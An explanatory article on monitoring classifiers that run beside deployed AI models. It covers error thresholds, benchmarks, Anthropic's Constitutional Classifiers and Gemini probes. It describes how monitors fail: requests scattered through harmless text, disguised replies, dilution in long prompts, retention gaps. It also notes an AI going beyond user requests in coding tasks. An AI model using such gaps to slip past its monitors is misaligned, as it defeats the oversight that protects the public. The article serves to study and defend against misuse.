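# Monitoring classifiers on deployed frontier AI models: how they work, what they catch and what they leave unprotected

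## What a monitoring classifier is and how its errors are counted

A monitoring classifier is a model that runs beside the larger AI model that answers users. It scores the traffic for a defined kind of harm and triggers an action when the score is high enough. Its only output is a number or a label. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all run such classifiers on their public models. Other developers offer similar models, usually called guardrails or guards, to businesses that build their own AI products.

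Most monitoring classifiers read the text of the user's messages, the model's replies, or both. Others read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. A very small classifier that reads activations is called a probe, and Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models.

### Why add a second model

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The usual reason for adding a second model to monitor them is that refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), current methods change a model's surface behaviour but not its capabilities. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, can therefore still reach that knowledge. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals altogether. Training harder against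 every known jailbreak makes the model start refusing ordinary medical questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also says that refusal training is not robust enough, which is why Google DeepMind monitors as well.

Refusals also fail when nobody is attacking the model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. From these results, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of the model's own replies would break the company's harassment policy. At ten million replies a day, that would be about 860 a day.

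The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts protective measures into five families. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, though the same biology is used in vaccine research, and a model can sometimes assemble a dangerous capability from harmless parts. They can train the model to refuse. They can detect misuse and intervene, which is what classifiers are for. They can restrict access, for instance by checking that someone who asks for fewer limits is a medical researcher. They can also share information about threats with governments and other outsiders. Developers typically combine several of these measures because each has known weaknesses.

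The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that classifiers also have weaknesses. A general language model prompted to sort harmful text from harmless is quick to set up but expensive to run on every request. A model trained for the purpose is cheaper to run but takes longer to build. Probes cost the least, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the monitored model, and they may perform poorly on examples more complex than those they were trained on. Human reviewers are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read other people's private material.

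A second model gives an attacker two things to defeat, and developers can adjust it without retraining the large one. How much protection it adds depends on whether the two models fail on the same inputs. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

### One request, from prompt to action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a common pesticide poisons people as well as insects. An input check scores the question first. If the score is high, the system can stop there, which saves the cost of running the main model, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. The pesticide question is school-level chemistry and should pass.

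As the main model then writes its answer, a probe can score its activations. OpenAI serves the two stronger GPT-5.6 models with classifiers of this kind, which can halt an answer partway. An output check scores the reply itself, either afterwards or at the same time, because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, for example, a monitor inspects the finished picture before the user sees it and blocks it if it breaks policy.

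When a score passes the set limit, the classifier has flagged the item, and something has to happen. The options run from mild to severe:

- The system logs the item and the user notices nothing.
- It steers the reply. If a classifier suggests that a user is producing spam or malware, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains, the company can add instructions to the model's hidden prompt on the spot.
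- It sends the request to a less capable model, a practice known as fallback. OpenAI offers a voluntary version, in which users who run into the GPT-5.6 safeguards can retry on a weaker model.
- It blocks the reply.
- It passes the item to a person. Reviewers read the flag in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, because software can pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent or nuance.
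- The company warns the user or bans the account and, in rare cases, tells the police.

### Checks before the reply and checks afterwards

A real-time check has to run while the user waits, so it has a fraction of a second or so to finish. It usually judges one exchange or one conversation, and it is the only kind of check that can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user.

Later checks run on stored traffic, too late to stop the answer in question, but they can take longer and compare many conversations. Some misuse is visible only through such comparison, as when one account produces four thousand variants of an unremarkable political post, which together look like an influence operation. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account. The Frontier Model Forum adds that stored logs let developers find what the real-time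 classifiers missed, and that classifiers reading one item at a time are weak against a harmful project broken into harmless-looking pieces.

A later check requires stored text, but many business customers have negotiated zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not store their prompts and replies after processing them.

Companies now look for many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, threats of violence, fraud, spam, and help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also look for attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. With AI agents, which act on computers as well as talking, companies also look for misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI found that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely.

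Much child sexual abuse material is already known to investigators, so software can find it by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database. A classifier is needed only for images nobody has catalogued. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Fingerprints accounted for 12,614 of them and the classifier for 2,018. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes the same two methods.

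### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The set limit is called the threshold. Kramár and colleagues write the rule for a probe like this:

flag the request if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

Here X stands for the activations the request produces, f for the probe, b for a constant learned in training, and τ for the threshold. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Classifiers that read text often compare a score with a threshold too.

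Three quantities describe how well the rule does:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. The remainder, the share it catches, is often called recall or the detection rate.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

Ten invented requests show what the threshold does. Five are harmful and score 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.35. Five are harmless and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1; the 0.4 might be the pesticide question. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier catches four harmful requests and wrongly flags one harmless one. At 0.3 it catches all five harmful requests but wrongly flags two harmless ones, including the pesticide question. At 0.75 it flags no harmless requests but misses two harmful ones. No threshold gets all ten right because the scores overlap; that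 would take a better classifier, one that scores every harmful request above every harmless one.

OpenAI chose a deliberately cautious setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. The company admits that this creates friction for harmless users. The tenfold figure doesn't show how much of the blocked activity was harmful, so we can't tell how much of the increase is protection and how much is friction.

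### What guardrail benchmarks measure

Guards that anyone can download or rent are easier to compare. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems, some of them purpose-built guards and some general language models with a short instruction to classify. They left out the classifiers that Anthropic builds around its own models, since outsiders cannot run those separately. A few of their results:

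| Test | System | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode (guard) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Plain requests | GPT-5.2 (general model) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| Plain requests | Lakera Guard (guard) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| Plain requests | ShieldGemma 2B (guard) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |
| Jailbreak attempts | Lakera Guard (guard) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
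| Jailbreak attempts | GPT-5.2 (general model) | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |

Lakera Guard has the highest catch rate in the jailbreak test, 95.3%, but that figure is nearly useless by itself because the guard also flags four in five of the harmless prompts. ShieldGemma 2B has the opposite fault of flagging too little.

Qwen3Guard comes close to isolating the effect of changing the threshold. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", and the operator decides how to treat the controversial group. Counting it as harmful, the strict mode, gives the 94.9% catch rate in the table. Counting it as harmless lowers the rate to 82.3%. The strict mode produced no false positives, but this result reflects the test as much as the guard. Waibl and colleagues used 300 prompts chosen to be unambiguously harmless, so the test left out the borderline questions that a strict setting would be likely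 to flag wrongly. Even for easy prompts, zero errors in 300 is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean 130,000 false flags a day on ten million exchanges.

The choice of harmless examples matters this much in other tests too. On *TRACE* (2026), another benchmark, a guard called PolyGuard-8B ranks among the better balanced of 18 models at judging prompts, missing 9.58% of the harmful ones and flagging 9.11% of the harmless ones. The two PolyGuard models in *BELLS-O* caught a similar share of harmful requests but flagged only 0.3% of the harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) isolates the effect by holding the false positive rate at 1% while swapping the harmless prompts. When those are everyday instructions, ShieldGemma catches 80 to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on the source.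 When they contain alarming words, staying within 1% requires a much higher threshold, and the catch rate falls to between 15 and 31%. WildGuard, a different guard in the same test, is barely affected. Still, a buyer can learn very little from a false positive rate without a description of the harmless traffic used to measure it.

Harmless requests that look like attacks are the hardest to classify. The typical purpose-built detector in *BELLS-O* flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the typical general model. Waibl and colleagues suspect that the detectors respond to the form of an attack rather than to what the person wants. An operator who wants to know about anyone writing requests in that form might count some of those flags as correct.

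General models judge better than purpose-built guards but are slower. On plain requests and replies, the guards were about five times faster. Artificial Analysis points out that the added delay affects every request. An input check can run while the main model is already working, which hides part of the delay. The delay from an output check is harder to hide, because the system may have to hold text back until the classifier has read it. Probes add very little delay. In the ShieldGemma comparison, separate guards took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a single graphics card, while a probe that shared the main model's computation added 4 milliseconds.

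Cost is also a reason to use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only doubtful items to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues note that running a second model as capable as the first on all traffic could double the cost.

### When harm is one exchange in a hundred thousand

All of these benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful material than live traffic does. In the *BELLS-O* test of plain requests, 1,100 of 1,400 are harmful, while on a real service almost none are. A flag on live traffic is therefore less likely to be correct, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

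Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, a lower false positive rate than most systems in the table have. Each day, it catches 90 harmful exchanges, misses 10, and wrongly flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 5,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 1.8%.

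The general formula, with p for the share of traffic that is harmful, r for the catch rate and f for the false positive rate, is

precision = p·r ÷ (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

With p at one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, about 95% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. So a company cannot carry a precision figure over from a benchmark, or from one kind of harm to another, without knowing how common the harm is in its own traffic.

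A flag from the classifier in the example is informative, because it raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from one in 100,000 to about one in 57, but that is still too low to justify severe action. Blocking every flagged reply would block 5,000 harmless ones, or one exchange in 2,000, and some companies will accept that where the harm is a weapon. Fallback disrupts those users less. Banning every flagged user would be indefensible, because it would ban 5,000 innocent people a day to catch 90 harmful users.

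Human reviewers can check the flags, but at five minutes each, 5,090 flags would take 424 hours. That is 53 people working eight-hour shifts every day for one kind of harm. Each reviewer would see fewer than two real cases among some 96 flags per shift, which makes it hard to stay alert. They would also read the exchanges of about 5,000 people a day who did nothing wrong. Raising the threshold reduces the number of flags. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.005% and the catch rate to 70%, reviewers would get 570 flags a day, 12% of them correct, but the service would miss 30 harmful exchanges a day instead of 10. A company can also use another classifier to filter the flags first, or wait to review an account until it has several flags.

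Outsiders seldom have the published figures to do this calculation for a real service. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. In the previous half-year, it reversed 1,700 bans out of 52,000 appeals, about 3%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier got worse, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The reversals also leave out wrongly banned people who never appealed, and the number of appeals in the first half of 2026 was only about 3% of the number of bans.

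The ten misses are even harder to count, because reviewers read what the classifier flags and don't see what it lets through. A 10% miss rate is also not stable once somebody is trying to get past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, a person who tried seven times would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. They would also have set off about six flags, which is a good reason to add up flags by account.

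Developers estimate misses through red-teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give these testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimate is cautious. It also advises developers to keep measuring after release, since a safeguard can weaken as attackers find new methods.

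## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are the monitoring classifiers that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company published the first version in early 2025 and one that needs much less computing power in January 2026. It designed both mainly against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) justifies this focus by arguing that an amateur would need reliable help from a chatbot. Making a weapon takes many steps, each needs detailed instructions, and an amateur can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that occasionally yields one good answer is therefore much less useful to an amateur than a method that works nearly every time.

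### Turning a list of rules into a classifier

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of the kinds of content a classifier should allow and the kinds it should block. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about how Claude should behave.) The chemical-weapons list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, but prohibits content about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

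To train a classifier, Anthropic needs thousands of examples on each side of that line, and it uses language models to write them. A model without refusal training writes questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Anthropic also adds ordinary harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

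Sharma and colleagues found that without the allowed half of the list, the classifiers refuse too much, presumably because nothing in the training data separates a question about chemistry from a question about chemical weapons. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier that anyone can download, goes further by pairing harmful categories with examples of harmless requests that fall just outside those categories.

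A written list is also easy to change. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for its Claude Fable 5 model, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. These changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had trained further for the task. The input classifier read the user's message. The output classifier read Claude's reply as it appeared and, after every token (a word or piece of a word), produced a score estimating whether the finished reply would be harmful. Once a score passed the threshold, the system stopped the reply. Checking only the finished reply would have been too late, because users see the text as Claude writes it.

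### How the first version did in tests

Before it had a version it could deploy, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

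To mark the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a model without safeguards, made a checklist of the details in its replies, and had a language model score each report against the checklist. A report passed a question if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the marking more than in the classifiers, so their answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report looked universal at first because a bug kept sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it.

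The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so this result is weak evidence of how a usable product would perform. For the next version, Anthropic built smaller classifiers, moved the thresholds, extended the list of harmless content, and limited coverage to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, reports that automatically generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was too few for the increase to be statistically significant. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the broader list covering all four kinds of weapon, the false positive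 rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, so the 0.38-point increase was low partly because the new version covered less.

The 86% also depends on how the researchers chose the prompts. They discarded those that failed even on an unrestricted model, so the remaining ones were attacks that could work. On a sample of prompts from the bounty participants, refusal training alone let through only about 14%, and the prototype's two classifiers cut this to 0.5%. The participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, and the answers then earned few points. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) points out that an attack success rate depends on the whole evaluation pipeline, including the choice of questions, attacks and grader. The fall from 86% to 4.4% is good evidence that the classifiers stop attacks like those tested, but neither number can be compared with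 a rate from another test.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, all after the first five days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

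The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas an amateur weapon-maker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and banned nobody for triggering them, although on a live service it could update the classifiers and ban users.

### Reading the reply together with the question

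Further testing showed two ways to get past separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material so that the input classifier didn't block it. They could also get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which evaluated the reply without the question.

The second problem is that whether a reply is harmful can depend on the earlier messages. "Use twice as much of the second one" could come from a cake recipe or from instructions for something dangerous. More training on replies wouldn't fix this, because the reply doesn't contain the information needed to tell which.

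Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the user's message alone. Then, as Claude writes, it scores the reply together with the user's message, a batch of reply tokens at a time. This also helps with scattered requests, because the pieces often come together in the reply. The change needed no new training method, because the researchers found that their ordinary input classifiers already worked well when given the reply too.

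The researchers compared the two designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities". An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, or about half as many per attempt. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The two designs guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this mattered much.

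Disguising a request or a reply also makes the model's help less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack of this general kind and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two suggests that some disguises weaken the model much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to look for those.

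The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the replies. The rest of the 2026 design is mostly meant to reduce that compute.

### A probe first, then a second classifier

The researchers first tried a cascade of two language models. A small one read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to one roughly three times its size. They then replaced the small model with a probe, which reuses Claude's own activations. In the final system, a request goes through these steps:

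1. As Claude processes the exchange, the probe scores it token by token.
2. If the probe's score stays below a first threshold, nothing else happens. This is the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. Otherwise the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task, which reads the text of both sides.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is above a second threshold.

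The probe is a weighted sum of activations from all of Claude's layers, simpler than some of the probes Google DeepMind has tried on Gemini. Most of the difficulty is in training it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, a probe trained to match the label at every token would learn to score the shared opening at about 0.5, which doesn't help classify either conversation.

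Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the raw score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd word can't cause a flag. They also gave each position t in the text a weight in training that depends on its averaged raw score z:

weight at t = exp(z at t) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all positions

Positions with high scores get most of the weight. The classifier therefore receives almost no penalty for giving the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score, as long as it scores some other part high. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to cut off a reply.

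On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, a lower rate than for the small language model and nearly as low as for the Haiku classifier. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to use it alone to refuse requests.

The combined score is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

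where each z is a raw score, before conversion by σ. Take the question about why a pesticide poisons people, with invented scores. The probe gives it a raw score of 1, or 0.73 after conversion, and the system escalates it. The second classifier reads the text and gives it −3, or 0.05. The combination is −0.8, or 0.31, and with a threshold of 0.5 the question passes. Now take a disguised harmful request that scores 3 on the probe and −1 on the classifier. The classifier alone would have let it through at 0.27, but the combination is 1.2, or 0.77, and the system refuses.

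Averaging two models' scores only helps if the models make different mistakes, and the probe and the Haiku classifier seem to. On the recorded attacks, their scores were less closely correlated than those of the two language models, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. The researchers picked the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure the result, which overstates the combination's performance a little, but equal weights did nearly as well.

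If the probe scores a harmful exchange below the first threshold, no other part of the cascade checks it. That threshold therefore has to be low, which makes the probe raise many false alarms. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused roughly one in 110 of those.

In its plain-language summary from January 2026, Anthropic adds that it found the probe useful against jailbreaks partly because internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's output. The 7,000 recorded attacks can't show that activations are harder to manipulate, because nobody could adapt those attacks to the probe. The later red-teaming of the complete system is better evidence, though it doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

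### What it costs

The running cost of a cascade is simple to write down:

cost = cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage

The published figures set the cost of the old pair of classifiers at 100. On that scale the cascade of two language models cost 27.8, and its first stage accounted for about 77% of this, or 21.4. The other 6.4 paid for running the second stage on a tenth of the traffic, so running it on everything would have cost about 64:

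21.4 + 0.10 × 64 ≈ 27.8

Escalating half as much would have saved only 3.2. The expensive part was having any language model, even a small one, read all the traffic. A probe takes that cost close to zero. In an illustration with Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier at about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. With the probe as first stage, the sum becomes

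0 + 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5

The exchange classifier's figure was 150, so this is the roughly 40-fold saving in computation reported in the paper's abstract. The saving is about 29-fold against the older pair of classifiers. Part of it comes from a newer model and better engineering, not from probes, because these make the newer second stage less computationally demanding than the original exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the total added computation is about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

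*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a short instruction to have Claude rate the safety of a conversation after each reply. This takes little extra compute because it reuses Claude's processing of the conversation, which is still in the model's working memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, which also misses some misuse. The false positive rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 cascade refuses, so the method would be a poor basis for blocking replies. Anthropic uses it to find misuse for review and to improve its other classifiers.

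### How many requests it refuses

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live requests without affecting what users get. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%.

The two figures measure rather different things. The 0.38% was an increase over Claude's own refusals, in 5,000 conversations, with a list that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, over a month, with a list that covers all four kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design with a comparable list, which makes for a fairer comparison:

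| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then second classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

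On this measure, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, but the final system refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it. The differences are small and the rates come from different models' traffic at different times, so I would not read much into their order.

The 0.05% figure counts every flag, including any correct ones, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Most of the flags are probably wrong, because weapons requests are so rare. The refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on traffic in general, and the probe's false alarms on scientific requests suggest the same pattern. A chemistry teacher could be refused far more often than once in 2,000 questions, while most users never see a refusal.

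### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

The last row of the table comes from an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. They found no method that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

This shows that a universal jailbreak was too hard for these people to find in that time and for that money. It is evidence of robustness, since similar programmes found universal jailbreaks in earlier designs, but it doesn't show that none exists. Participants in the 2025 public challenge spent about twice as many hours and found a universal jailbreak only near the end.

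The best reason for caution about the result comes from the cascade of two language models. Its bounty programme also ended without a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a system only against the people who take part, and a government or a well-funded criminal group may have more skill, better tools and a stronger motive than $35,000.

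The ranking also rests on small counts. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming the discoveries are random, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably harder to break, but the nearly fourfold difference between 0.019 and 0.005 is very uncertain.

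A yes-or-no measure also hides partial success. An attack that gets answers to seven questions out of eight isn't universal by this definition, and neither is one that gets a perfect answer to the only question the attacker cares about. Sharma and colleagues defend the measure with a simple model, which they call illustrative, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. Someone who can retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere would do much better than 0.6%, as would an expert who needs help with only one step.

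The results also depend on the grader, because a language model judges what counts as "half the detail". *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six ways of grading jailbreaks and found that their agreement with people differed substantially, even with the same underlying model. Anthropic checked its own grader after the public challenge and found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome in a rerun with fixes. This suggests that the grader is reliable, but it is weaker evidence that the checklist separates dangerous instructions from textbook knowledge, which Sharma and colleagues list as a weakness.

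In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the new system, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic no longer aims to prevent jailbreaks completely. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this probably impossible and says the company wants the remaining universal jailbreaks to be so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The number of hours an attack takes and the number of flags the attacker triggers along the way are therefore more informative than whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak.

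A jailbreak's severity depends on more than its universality. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes three further criteria: whether the jailbreak still works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could reproduce it. Anthropic has drafted its own severity scale with partner companies. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak.

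## Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues, who developed the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that simple probes that worked acceptably on short prompts missed nearly every such request when it was inside a very long prompt.

Google DeepMind chose cyber misuse because it is hard to classify. A request to find the flaws in a login page could come from the page's owner or from an attacker. Either way, it looks much like an ordinary programming request, and those make up a large part of Gemini's use.

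### How a probe learns from activations

Kramár and colleagues use the activations from a single layer, halfway through Gemini, whereas Anthropic's probe reads all of Claude's layers. Training has four steps:

1. The researchers collect prompts and give each a label ℓ, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt.
2. Gemini processes each prompt once, and the researchers save the activations X to disk.
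3. The probe f, which starts with random weights, gives each prompt a score p = σ(f(X) + b).
4. An optimiser adjusts the weights and b to reduce the total loss over all the prompts, then repeats this 1,000 times.

The loss for one prompt is

loss = −ℓ·log(p) − (1 − ℓ)·log(1 − p)

An attack that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes affect training the most. Training doesn't change Gemini. The training set had only 3,175 prompts. Because the activations were saved to disk, the researchers could try a new probe design without running Gemini again.

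The simplest design is the linear probe, which scores each token and averages the scores:

f(X) = (1/n) × Σ w·x_j

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. w·x_j means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes one multiplication and one addition per activation, and Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer the user. Kramár and colleagues estimate that even their more elaborate probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model classify the prompt.

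### Why averaging fails on long prompts

Suppose that ten tokens in a prompt reveal an attack and score 5 each, while every other token scores 0. If the prompt has 20 tokens, the average is 2.5. If it has 10,000 tokens, the harmless ones dilute the average to 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005, which is practically the same as for a harmless prompt. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 wouldn't help, because the probe would then flag many harmless prompts over small random variations in their scores.

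An attention probe reduces the problem by taking a weighted average. It learns to compute both a score and a weight for every token. Suppose it gives each of the ten revealing tokens 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 10,000-token prompt, the weighted average is then about 2.5, which is easy to detect. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and at 900,000 tokens the average falls to 0.055, because the harmless tokens together far outweigh the revealing ones.

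The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, takes the highest-scoring token instead:

f(X) = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here y_j is the list of activations for token j after a small neural network has transformed it. Each v_h is a list of learned weights, called a head, which can respond to a different sign of an attack. The probe takes the highest token score for each head and adds these scores together. With one head, the example scores 5 at any length.

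A maximum is less reliable on long prompts because one misleading token is enough to raise it, and a long prompt is more likely to contain one. If one harmless token in ten million gets a high score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of containing such a token, while a 900,000-token prompt has a nearly 9% chance.

The researchers chose a compromise design for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Ten revealing tokens in a row that each score 5 still produce a 5, while a single stray 5 among nine zeros produces only 0.5 if the weights are equal.

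### Test data that differ from the training data

A classifier often does worse on material unlike its training examples (distribution shift). Kramár and colleagues deliberately built this shift into their study. The ordinary harmless prompts used for training came from one Google product and those used for testing from another. None of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold were about programming, while all of those in the test were.

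The biggest shift between training and testing was in length, because most of the probes trained only on short prompts. The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests had appeared in the training data. Other tests used conversations that turn malicious over several messages, known jailbreaks, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

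The researchers used a weighted average of the error rates to choose thresholds and compare designs. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, the false negative rate 5, and the false positive rate on the security questions 2. The low weight on the security questions means the researchers would rather occasionally inconvenience security professionals than programmers in general.

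| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
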